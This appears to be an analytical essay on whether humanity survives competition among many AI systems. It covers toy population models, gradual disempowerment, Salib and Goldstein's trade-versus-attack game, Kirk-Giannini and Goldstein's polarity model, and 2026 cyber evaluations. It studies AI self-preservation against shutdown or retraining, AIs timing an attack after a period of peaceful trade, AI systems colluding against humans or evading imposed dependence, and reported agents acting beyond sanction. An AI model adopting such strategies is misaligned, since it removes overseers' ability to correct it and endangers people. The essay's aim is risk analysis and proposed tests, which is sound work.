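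Older forms of life sometimes survive the arrival of new ones. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* points out that bacteria carried on after animals and plants evolved, and that some of them found new homes in animals' guts. But many of the large animals that appeared in the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago, left no descendants. A simple model helps to explain why newcomers leave room for older forms of life in some cases and not in others.

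### A model of two competing populations

Ecologists often describe competition between two species with the Lotka-Volterra equations. The version below uses invented numbers and is only an illustration. H is the size of the human population and A is the size of the AI population, both in arbitrary units.

- Growth of H = r × H × (1 − (H + aA) ÷ 10)
- Growth of A = s × A × (1 − (A + bH) ÷ 1,000)

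Humans could reach a population of 10 units without AI systems, and AI systems could reach 1,000 without humans. The rates *r* and *s* are how fast the two populations grow when they have plenty of room. Each AI unit takes up the room of *a* human units, for example by using land or water, and each human unit takes up the room of *b* AI units, with *b* set to 1 here.

If a is 0.05, a full population of 1,000 AI units takes up the room of 50 human units. There was only room for 10, so humans die out. If a is 0.005, the AI systems take up the room of about 5 human units, and humans survive at about 5 units.

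Both outcomes are stable in the biologist's sense, so if a is 0.05 and r is 2% a year, a small group of surviving humans among 1,000 AI units would shrink by about 8% a year until nobody was left.

| Room each AI unit takes from humans (a) | AI units possible without humans | Humans end up at | AI ends up at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.005 | 1,000 | about 5 | about 995 |
| 0.005 | 1,500 | about 2.5 | about 1,497 |
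| 0.005 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| −0.005 | 1,000 | about 15 | about 985 |

With these numbers, humans survive only if *a* times the number of AI units possible without them is less than 10. If the AI economy doubles in size, each unit must therefore take up half as much room just to leave humans where they were. In the third and fourth rows of the table, each AI unit takes up no more room than before, but there are more units, and eventually humans have nothing left.

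In the last row, each AI unit makes room for more humans, perhaps by inventing better crops. Today's AI systems may well have this effect overall. Hoping that humans will keep a place partly means hoping that *a* stays negative, or at least very small, as AI systems grow more numerous and need people less.

The equations leave a lot out. They treat *a* as fixed, although AI systems could choose to take up less room, or governments could make them. They include trade only as a change in *a*. But they do show that humans could lose their place without any AI system attacking them.

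### How it could happen without an attack

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no particular person or machine is to blame. In one of them, companies adopt software to help their managers, and it soon does nearly all of the managers' work. Companies that refuse it fall behind. The automated companies trade materials, construction, electricity and precision manufacturing mostly with each other, until together they need nothing from anyone else. They retire their human workers on generous terms and sell people plenty of cheap goods.

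Because the goods are cheap, regulators who judge companies by their benefit to consumers can't easily show that anything is wrong. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

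Critch then changes the details. In one variant, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and the rest have to follow. The story ends the same way each time. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one company would achieve little as long as competition still rewarded the others for producing as much as possible.

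Making each company's AI faithfully serve its shareholders would solve only part of the problem. In Critch's stories, the companies' true objectives are networks of parameters that nobody can read. If the AI systems really served the shareholders, they would notice that they were running out of drinking water and have the company stop. But each company could still benefit its owners by doing damage that falls mostly on others. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can adopt a process that earns its owners 1 unit and does 5 units of damage to the air. If the damage falls equally on the owners of all the companies, each company's owners bear only 0.005 units of the damage from their own process, so an AI that serves them faithfully adopts it. When all 1,000 companies have done so, every group of owners has gained 1 unit and lost 5.

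People have solved similar problems before, such as pollution, by making rules. The rules work because governments can still enforce them and have reasons to listen to the people who breathe the air. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about how those reasons could disappear.

For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers, and their spending gives companies a reason to make what people want. States need citizens too, to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse an order. The paper compares a state that gets its revenue from AI companies to today's oil states, which can rely less on taxing their citizens and so have less need to listen to them.

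It distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get the necessities of life because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment can become absolute even while human incomes are rising. Suppose human incomes grow tenfold while the AI economy grows ten-thousandfold, and competition for land raises its price fiftyfold. People can then afford ten times as much of anything whose price hasn't changed, such as films and perhaps medicines, but only a fifth as much land to grow food on.

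Redistribution could help, but the paper warns that it only shifts the problem. People who live on payments from the state depend on it continuing to care about them when it no longer needs them. States also compete with each other. Scientific American describes two hypothetical countries run by AI. One devotes itself to its people's every wish, while the other spends less on its people and more on technology. The second country grows stronger, may take over the first, and might eventually get rid of its own people as well.

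According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts like these share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. If it stopped while factories and armies still needed people, people would keep some of their bargaining power. But that would save humanity by keeping AI systems weak, so anyone hoping for a balance among very powerful AI systems can't count on it.

### Could machines and living things share a planet?

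Forrest Landry, a philosopher of design, and Remmelt Ellen, who has helped explain Landry's work, argue that any AI able to maintain itself would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever its makers intended. They call this process substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material an AI runs on.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* explains the mechanism. An AI's parts wear out, so an AI that lasts must make replacements, which requires mines, factories and suitable surroundings. The parts also vary, and those that happen to affect the world in ways that help produce more parts like themselves become more common. Over time, the machinery as a whole shifts towards creating the conditions it needs, which are very different from those living things need. For example, making computer chips involves temperatures that would kill anything alive, and the oxygen and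 water that people need corrode metal.

*Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that no self-sufficient machine ecosystem can be compatible with life, even in principle, and that the only safe course is not to build one. The mechanism is plausible, since it is ordinary natural selection applied to hardware, but impossibility is a much stronger claim. A furnace can be hot inside without heating the countryside, and the argument would have to show that no set of controls could hold for long enough to matter. An AI that inspected its machinery and destroyed variants that spread in harmful ways might hold selection back for a very long time.

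Different needs can also make it easier to live together. Species compete less when they eat different food. Scientific American raises the hopeful possibility that machines, which have no use for oxygen or organic food, might mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to us. Such machines would be unlikely to fight us over the air, but they would also have no reason to protect it, and might ruin it without noticing or caring.

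AI systems could also ruin the climate just by growing. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). Suppose an AI economy starts at that rate, gets its power from nuclear fusion and increases its energy use by 10% a year. After about 43 years it would use 1,200 terawatts, about 1% of the rate at which the Earth absorbs energy from sunlight. Its waste heat would then warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air so far. About 24 years later, the effect would be ten times as strong. Machines that can tolerate more heat than humans can would have little reason of their own to stop growing at that point.

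Continued growth is enough to cause this if nobody who needs a cool planet can limit it, even if no law of nature makes machines destroy life.

### Why AI systems might keep trading with people

The case for a lasting human place begins with comparative advantage, an old idea in economics. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates it with a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work. An accountant who takes a full hour charges her $300. The lawyer is better at both jobs, yet she still comes out $200 ahead by hiring the accountant. The accountant has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less than the lawyer does by preparing them.

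AI systems could similarly be better than people at everything and still hire them. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Its chips can't search for primes while they are steering a repair robot, so it might give humans a vaccine formula in exchange for looking after its computers. The better the AI gets at finding primes, the more primes it gives up by doing anything else, so in this example greater ability gives it more reason to hire people.

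But an AI might prefer to take what humans own rather than trade with them, and humans might prefer to switch the AI off. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, describe this as a game in which humans can attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI can attack by permanently taking away humans' power to interfere. The table lists the human payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
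|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000, rather than the 3,000 it would have got if neither had attacked.

Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Giving it a right not to be switched off might help a little. In one version, humans exploit the AI but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, while humans get 3,500. This arrangement is fragile because humans must give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. That would be impossible if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000.

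Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the company-like rights that Salib proposed on AXRP, above all the right to make contracts. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there would be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce small contracts, for example by making an AI deliver a vaccine formula and making the buyer pay for it. Suppose each such deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from an attack, so each does best by trading for as long as the other does.

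Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack should still strike first. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help here too, by signaling that humans intend to trade.

### How long would the trade have to last?

The figure of 1,667 deals doesn't account for the chance that trade ends early. When players care less about later payoffs, sometimes no number of promised deals is enough for trade to win, although Salib and Goldstein say that such players will generally just need more deals. If there is a fixed chance after each deal that there will never be another, the expected earnings from trade are 3 divided by that chance, which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, each side must expect trade to last more than four and a half years on average.

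An AI might also know roughly when it will stop needing people. In the game, a player who attacks gets only the payoff from attacking, but a real AI would keep what it had already earned from trade. Its best plan could therefore be to trade until human work was worth little, then attack. Humans who saw this coming would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein recognise part of the problem when they say the peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed last round.

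The game also treats all AI systems as one player. If ten rival systems shared the gains from trading with humans, each would earn only 0.3 per round. A system that could seize everything would then need 16,667 rounds of trade to match the 5,000 it would gain by doing so. Its rivals would lose their trade too, so they might try to stop it, but they would face the difficulties of deterrence already discussed.

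Still, the argument shows that an AI with bad values may have selfish reasons to keep the peace for years. Salib and Goldstein don't claim it works for every AI. They write that "we are dead either way" if an AI is so powerful that it risks nothing by attacking and gains nothing from trade. They suggest delaying the arrival of such an AI by forbidding AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, and perhaps by building a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. Humans could live without those chips much more easily than AI systems could.

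They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases each side had plenty to offer the other and could expect that to continue, so we can learn little from them about what happens once one side has nothing to sell.

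### When a person costs more than they can earn

Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade at some price, but that price may be too low for a person to live on. Horses also had a comparative advantage in something, but once an engine could do a horse's daily work for less than the cost of its hay, no owner could profit by feeding the horse.

Some rough figures show how this could happen to people. An adult's food contains about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of energy a day. Crops turn less than 1% of the sunlight they receive into food, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. A field that feeds one person could therefore supply at least 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. Suppose a robot can do that person's work on 12 kilowatt-hours a day. No AI would pay the person more than 12 kilowatt-hours a day for the work, but an AI that wanted the field for solar panels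 would pay up to 50 in rent. So the person could find a job and still be unable to afford the land that grows their food.

Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. If AI systems are mainly short of energy, which humans also need, they have an incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The argument for trade works when AI systems are short of something that people don't use, such as specialised chips. Salib and Goldstein suggest that more powerful AI systems will tend to escape energy shortages, for instance by building fusion reactors.

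A shortage of chips could protect humans, but perhaps only temporarily. An AI economy with plenty of energy and too few chips would have a strong reason to build more chip factories. It could keep building them until it ran short of something harder to produce, such as land, certain metals or the planet's capacity to shed heat. Humans need at least two of these, so an AI economy that grows for centuries will probably run into limits that humans share.

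People might also keep some jobs because customers prefer a human to do them, just as some buyers pay extra for handmade goods. If the customers are all human, these jobs only move money among people. They would bring in money from the AI economy only if some AI systems also preferred human work.

### Living on property

Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that humans have a large advantage over horses because humans own capital. If people kept their shares, land and buildings through an enormous economic boom, they could become extremely rich without working. In the example above, a person who owned the field could keep eating the crop, whatever anyone else offered for it.

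So human survival might depend much less on jobs than on whether AI systems respect property. As described earlier, Hanson hoped they would, because they would need the same law among themselves. If humans owned only a small part of a vast economy, an AI would also gain little by overturning that law, so AI systems might leave eight billion people their fields.

Property rights have often failed to protect people whom the powerful could rob without risk. A footnote in *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent, confiscated everything they had, and used the money to look for more victims. The merchants were very useful to Portugal, and foreign traders grew reluctant to do business there, but the Inquisition carried on because it kept the gains while the whole country bore the losses. Salib and Goldstein use the case to show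 why AI systems would need legal protection from humans. The warning applies equally to humans who depend on AI systems for protection, and who might be much less useful than the merchants were.

People can also lose their property without being robbed. In 1887 the United States began to divide tribal land into private plots. By 1934, Native American holdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to about 48 million, partly because the government sold land it had declared surplus and partly because individual owners sold their plots. AI systems that were much better than people at bargaining might not need to break any law to acquire people's property. If human owners sold just 5% of their remaining land each generation and never bought any back, they would have about 8% left after 50 generations. A ban on such sales could prevent this, but somebody would have to enforce it against the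 richest buyers in the world.

A society's peaceful habits can do little for those outside it. Trade and property law have made humans much better off, but Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, mainly because people hunted them and cleared their forest. Most of the companies that cleared it had no hostility toward orangutans. Orangutans are good at things humans are bad at, such as living in treetops, but hardly anybody wants to pay for that, and the land is worth more as oil palm plantations.

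Unlike orangutans, humans can talk, sign contracts and go to court, and we will have written the first laws that govern AI systems. If orangutans had owned Borneo from the start and been able to defend their ownership in court, many more of them would probably be alive. But such rights help only those who can understand and defend them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI systems may come to write and interpret laws too complex for people to follow. Humans would then need AI lawyers that were truly on their side, which again requires some success at alignment.

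Property law therefore seems a better hope than wages, because it could support people who have nothing to sell. But it is also easier to take away, since an AI that stops respecting human property gains that property, while one that stops hiring humans only saves their pay. Both could give people decades of safety and wealth, but under neither would very capable, indifferent AI systems have a lasting reason to leave humans the things they need.

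### What would settle the question

The most useful thing researchers could track is which input most limits the production of AI services as an AI economy grows, and how much people need that same input. If chips remain the main limit, the case for trade gets stronger. If the limit shifts to electricity, water and land, people compete with machines for necessities, and *a* in the model is probably rising.

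Economists could also compare what the least skilled people can earn with the price of food, housing and energy in places where AI does most of the work. Average income is a poor guide because it can rise while the minimum cost of living rises too. A more direct test would be to look at companies with almost no human staff and no legal duty to employ anyone. If they keep hiring people at livable wages for some tasks long after machines can do them, comparative advantage is working as Salib and Goldstein hope.

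Whether property would protect humans is harder to test in advance. Historians could collect cases in which a group kept its wealth after losing its economic and military importance, and see what protected it. European aristocrats in some countries are encouraging examples, but the Portuguese merchants are not. Any such study has to include the groups that lost everything and then disappeared, or it will overestimate how often groups keep their wealth.

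Landry and Ellen's claim needs to be stated precisely enough to prove or refute. Even without such a statement, engineers could build small groups of robots that repair and copy themselves inside a sealed area, set a strict limit on heat or pollution, and see whether later generations get around it. If the limit held for thousands of generations while the robots' designs kept changing, the claim that control must fail would look much weaker. If the robots kept getting past the limit, people would have a strong reason not to try the same thing on an inhabited planet.

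## Would humanity survive the way to a balance, and would the balance last?

Even if competition among AI systems were heading for a balance that includes humans, humanity could die out on the way. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause put a single-celled predator into test tubes with its prey. The predators ate all the prey and then starved, although the equations of the time predicted that both populations would rise and fall in turn forever. In those equations, a population can shrink to a fraction of one organism and still recover, but a real population cannot recover once its last member dies.

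The same holds after a balance has formed. If it breaks down, a new one can form, but that matters to humanity only if people survive the breakdown.

### One winner or several

A balance needs several systems of similar power, and whichever AI gets ahead has a reason to disable the others while it can. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out when it would succeed. (Goldstein also co-wrote the argument that AI systems might keep trading with people.) Their basic model uses three lengths of time:

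- attack time, which the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables its rival;
- defence time, which the rival needs to make itself safe from such an attack;
- lag, which is how far the rival's development is behind the leader's.

The leader ends up alone if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag and defence time combined. If an attack takes 30 days, and the rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to defend itself, the rival is safe by day 18 and both survive. If an attack takes 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, the leader wins before the rival can start defending itself. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins however small the lag is.

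An AI that could attack a rival might still decide not to. If winning is worth 100 to it, leaving the rival alone is worth 40 and a failed attack is worth 20, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 25%. If the rival would retaliate so hard that failure is worth 0, the threshold rises to 40%. But if failing is no worse than leaving the rival alone, any chance of success makes an attack worthwhile.

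Having more rivals also discourages attacks, because an attacker has to beat all of them to rule alone. An attacker with an 80% chance of beating each rival has a 41% chance of beating all four if there are four, and a 13% chance of beating all nine if there are nine. This assumes that the rivals' defences fail independently. If they all run the same software, one flaw might make all of them vulnerable at once.

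Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI which doesn't know whether it is ahead will lean towards defence. Their model leaves out bargaining, which is why this result differs from the example with A and B, where better knowledge of who would win made war less likely. They doubt that AI systems could keep a bargain, since the one that is ahead could accept a concession and still attack later. So secrecy may keep the peace among AI systems that can't make binding deals, while openness may do so among those that can.

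Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that many winners would be safer for humanity than one. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives people a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, whereas about a tenth of a large population would be friendly. The argument is reasonable if a tenth is enough to protect people and the systems' values are independent. But if developers train the systems in similar ways, nearly all of them might turn out badly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that if AI systems fought persistent wars, gambling on a single ruler might be safer.

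### How close the leading developers are

At the end of 2026, several companies' best models are close in ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI ability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on this index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a one-point lead equals about 26 days of progress. In November, Anthropic overtook Google on a different index.

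Chinese developers are further behind, though how far depends on the measure. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 they have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. According to Stanford's AI Index, quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, the gap "has effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026. These findings may differ partly because the first measures time and the second measures scores, and a small gap in scores can take months to close. On cyber-security tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

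This is good evidence that several developers can stay close for years, at least while people do much of the work, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI systems improve themselves. If progress became ten times faster, a 26-day lead would equal eight or nine months of progress at today's pace. Public rankings can also miss systems that companies hold back. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI offers its most capable security model only to customers it has approved.

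### Would a fight among AI systems spare humans?

In one argument for optimism, early AI systems all fight one another. The argument assumes, as many warnings about AI do, that powerful systems pursue fixed goals whatever the consequences. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips is then threatened by humans and by every other AI, including its own next version if the developers adjust its goal. It would prefer to wait until it is strong enough to defeat humanity, but more rivals appear while it waits.

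As an invented example, suppose the only AI today has a 1% chance of defeating humanity, and that all the AIs existing when it attacks would have equal chances in the fight that follows. If its chance against humanity doubles each year while the number of AIs grows by half, it should wait. After six years it has a 64% chance of defeating humanity and there are about ten other AIs, so its overall chance of defeating humanity and then winning the fight among the AIs is about 5.6%. If instead its chance against humanity grows by half each year while the number of AIs doubles, its overall chance falls from 1% now to 0.75% next year and keeps falling, so it should attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail.

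In that second world, people would see a stream of clumsy attacks. AI systems would also try to win human trust by reporting each other's plots, and they would gang up on whichever system was closest to winning. Humans would have plenty of warning and might shut all of the systems down.

There have been some warnings of this kind. AISI reported in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. But OpenAI's agents helped each other attack Hugging Face rather than acting as mortal enemies. As A and B showed, even systems with incompatible goals can prefer making a deal to fighting.

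The argument also depends on people learning quickly. If a hundred independent attacks each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If people learned enough from every failure to halve the next attacker's chance, that figure would stay at about 2%. Even failed attempts could kill many people, according to the Redwood Research notes.

An AI that has no conflict with humans could still kill them while fighting another AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this the risk of becoming a "civilian casualty". People and data centres often depend on the same power stations, fuel supplies and ports. Smaller attacks already affect bystanders. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions that an AI-powered hack disabled some of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days.

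Being useful protects humans while AI systems are trading with them, but it could make humans targets once the systems are at war with each other. If one AI relies on human technicians, its enemy gains by killing them, and an engineered disease would kill them without damaging any machines. In the Second World War, Britain bombed the homes of German workers partly because those workers kept the factories running.

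A war between AI systems might stay inside computers, where one side could delete the other's copies or take over its machines without hurting anybody. This is most likely if attackers can win quickly by digital means. If digital defences are very strong, a determined attacker has more reason to attack power lines, factories and people.

### Attack and defence in 2026

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. In computer security, it can change as both sides put in more effort. For example, a program might have 100 flaws, of which the attacker and the defender each independently find the same share. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker can use only those it has found and the defender has missed.

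| Share of the flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 99% | about 1 |
| 99.9% | about 0.1 |

AI that finds flaws for both attackers and defenders could therefore make computers much less safe before it makes them safer. Even if the world would eventually settle into secure defences, it would first have to get through that less safe period, shown in the middle of the table.

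The strongest recent evidence in attackers' favour comes from AISI's tests of two OpenAI models, published on 1 December. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

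The test conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the older of the two models could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it reported no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Still, AISI estimates that comparable abilities might reach open-weight models in 2027.

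An episode in October gives defenders more hope. In August, security researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The maintainers planned to release a fix on 21 October, but details leaked a day early. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that somebody had already tried an attack on 17 October. Many organisations took their websites offline. By 26 October, SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on decoy servers but no widespread exploitation.

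The first confirmed break-ins came soon afterwards. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that attackers got into 25 servers, some allegedly belonging to organisations linked to the US government. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports still only a handful of confirmed break-ins by mid-November, after millions of attempts, though more may come to light.

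Defenders did well here partly because they found the flaws first and partly because the attack was hard to carry out on ordinary servers. But they were slow to install the fix. Nearly a week after the flaws became public, only about a quarter of the PHP services that reveal their version were running a safe one, and 32.5 million were not, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Better AI could solve the attackers' problems faster than millions of website owners install updates.

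A close race between AI developers does not guarantee a balance. If an attack realistically took 15 hours and defence took a week or more, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model would predict a single winner, even among developers who were exactly level. Those times are too pessimistic for developers, who can protect themselves much faster than the average website owner and would have their own AI systems defending them. Breaking into one network also falls far short of permanently disabling a rival.

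AI systems could be safe from each other while people remained easy to kill. Boudry expects attackers and defenders to go on adapting without either side winning for good. He may be right about conflicts between computer systems, because a defender can copy a software fix to a million machines in an hour and restore damaged ones from backups. But people can't be restored from backups, and a vaccine takes months to develop and give to everyone.

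### A small risk every year

Even a balance that looked secure would have some chance of breaking down each year, and some breakdowns would be fatal to humanity. If the chance of a fatal breakdown is 1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Chance of a fatal breakdown each year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
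| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The yearly risk of extinction under a balance affects whether one AI ruler or many would be better for humanity. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a single winner has a 10% chance of being good for humans. Suppose a good winner would keep humanity safe forever and a bad one would destroy it. Under a balance with a 1% yearly risk, humanity's chance of survival starts much higher than under a single winner, but it also falls to 10% after about 229 years. With a 0.1% yearly risk, that takes about 2,300 years.

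However, the risk could fall over time. If it started at 1% a year and shrank by a twentieth every year, humanity would have about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. So a balance can be worth having even if it is dangerous at first, as long as something keeps making it safer. If the risk levels off above zero, humanity will eventually die out, however low that level is.

A long peace is weak evidence of how large the yearly risk of war is. The world has gone about 80 years since 1945 without a nuclear war, but even with a constant risk of 3.7% a year, there would have been a 5% chance of avoiding one for that long. To be equally confident that a balance among AI systems has a yearly risk of failure below 0.1%, people would have to watch it hold for about 3,000 years.

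### What could hold a balance in place

Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AI systems, but suggests that cooperative ones could band together, with human help, against any that try to seize control. He calls this coalition an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. He compares it to groups of humans who have joined forces against would-be tyrants. Weapons helped these groups because they let a weak person defeat a strong one.

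A Leviathan, like Millidge's coalitions of weaker parties, has to be stronger than the strongest system. That is harder when power is very unequal, as it tends to be. If each AI has two-thirds the power of the one ranked above it, a long list of lower-ranked AIs together has about twice the leader's power. If each has only half, the leader has more power than all the others combined, however many there are.

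Hendrycks also warns that teaching AI systems to cooperate would be catastrophic if they then colluded against humans. He would keep the coalition dependent on people, for example by designing its members to work properly only when humans are doing well. Coral and the algae living inside it depend on each other in a similar way. The algae give the coral up to 90% of the organic material they make and get shelter in return. But he expects that competition might eventually lead AI systems to get around a dependence that people impose artificially. The coalition would then protect humans only if its members wanted to, so people would need to have aligned them already.

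Another possibility is a treaty enforced by an AI. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, an American and a Chinese AI jointly design a third, Consensus-1. Its overriding duty is to enforce a treaty between the two countries, regardless of later orders or attempts to retrain it. This would answer Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's doubt about bargains, because a leader could no longer accept a concession and then attack.

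In the forecast's hopeful ending, the American AI is aligned and people flourish under the treaty. In its other ending, both of the original AI systems are misaligned, so the joint AI they build serves their aims and kills nearly everyone. The two governments could rely on a joint AI only if they could trust its designers or check the design themselves. Checking the aims of an AI smarter than its inspectors is a large part of the alignment problem.

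Many people would fear such an enforcer even if it worked as planned. If it can stop any violator, it can probably also rule, which would make it a singleton of the kind Bostrom thinks could control harmful evolution. If nobody can retrain it, nobody can correct a mistake in the treaty. Countries that didn't help write the treaty would have to live under it, perhaps forever.

If an enforcer has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, creating it is about as risky as living for 51 years in a balance with a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster, or for five years in one with a 1% chance. This assumes that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, which many people would dispute. An enforcer with a narrow task, such as detecting engineered diseases, would be less frightening, but it would also leave more ways for the balance to fail. A treaty that expired after 50 years would let people correct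 mistakes, but its expiry would be another dangerous moment.

Some protections require less trust in AI systems. An AI can write a program together with a mathematical proof that the program lacks certain kinds of flaw, and a small, simple checker can confirm the proof whatever the AI's motives are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend giving defenders a head start in finding and fixing flaws, because this would make it harder for AI systems to disable each other and for a misaligned AI to disempower people. Such defences would lower the yearly risk, but they can't stop AI systems from buying up farmland or heating the planet.

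### What would settle the question

Developers could report how their best unreleased systems compare, to an inspector if not to the public, and they already have most of the information they would need. The reports would show whether developers are really only weeks apart, and whether the gap is growing as AI does more of the research.

AISI could put AI defenders into its simulated networks and vary how much less capable they are than the attacker. If equally capable defenders usually withstand the attack, several powerful systems could coexist for some time. If even equally capable defenders usually lose, a close race between developers offers little protection. The simulations should include a power grid and a hospital as well as the two sides' computers, so that researchers can measure the damage to bystanders.

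Measuring a yearly risk of 0.1% would take 3,000 years, but governments could keep a public record of near misses, as aviation authorities do. If serious incidents became rarer each year while AI systems grew more capable, that would be some evidence that the risk was shrinking. If incidents stayed equally common, or if people learned about them only months later, it would be unwise to count on surviving a century.

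Treaties are easier to test on a small scale. Two rival companies could jointly train an AI to enforce a minor agreement, while each secretly tries to build in a loophole that favours itself. If each can reliably find the other's loopholes, a jointly built enforcer becomes more plausible. If even expert teams miss them in today's models, governments should not trust an enforcer that two superintelligent systems designed for them.
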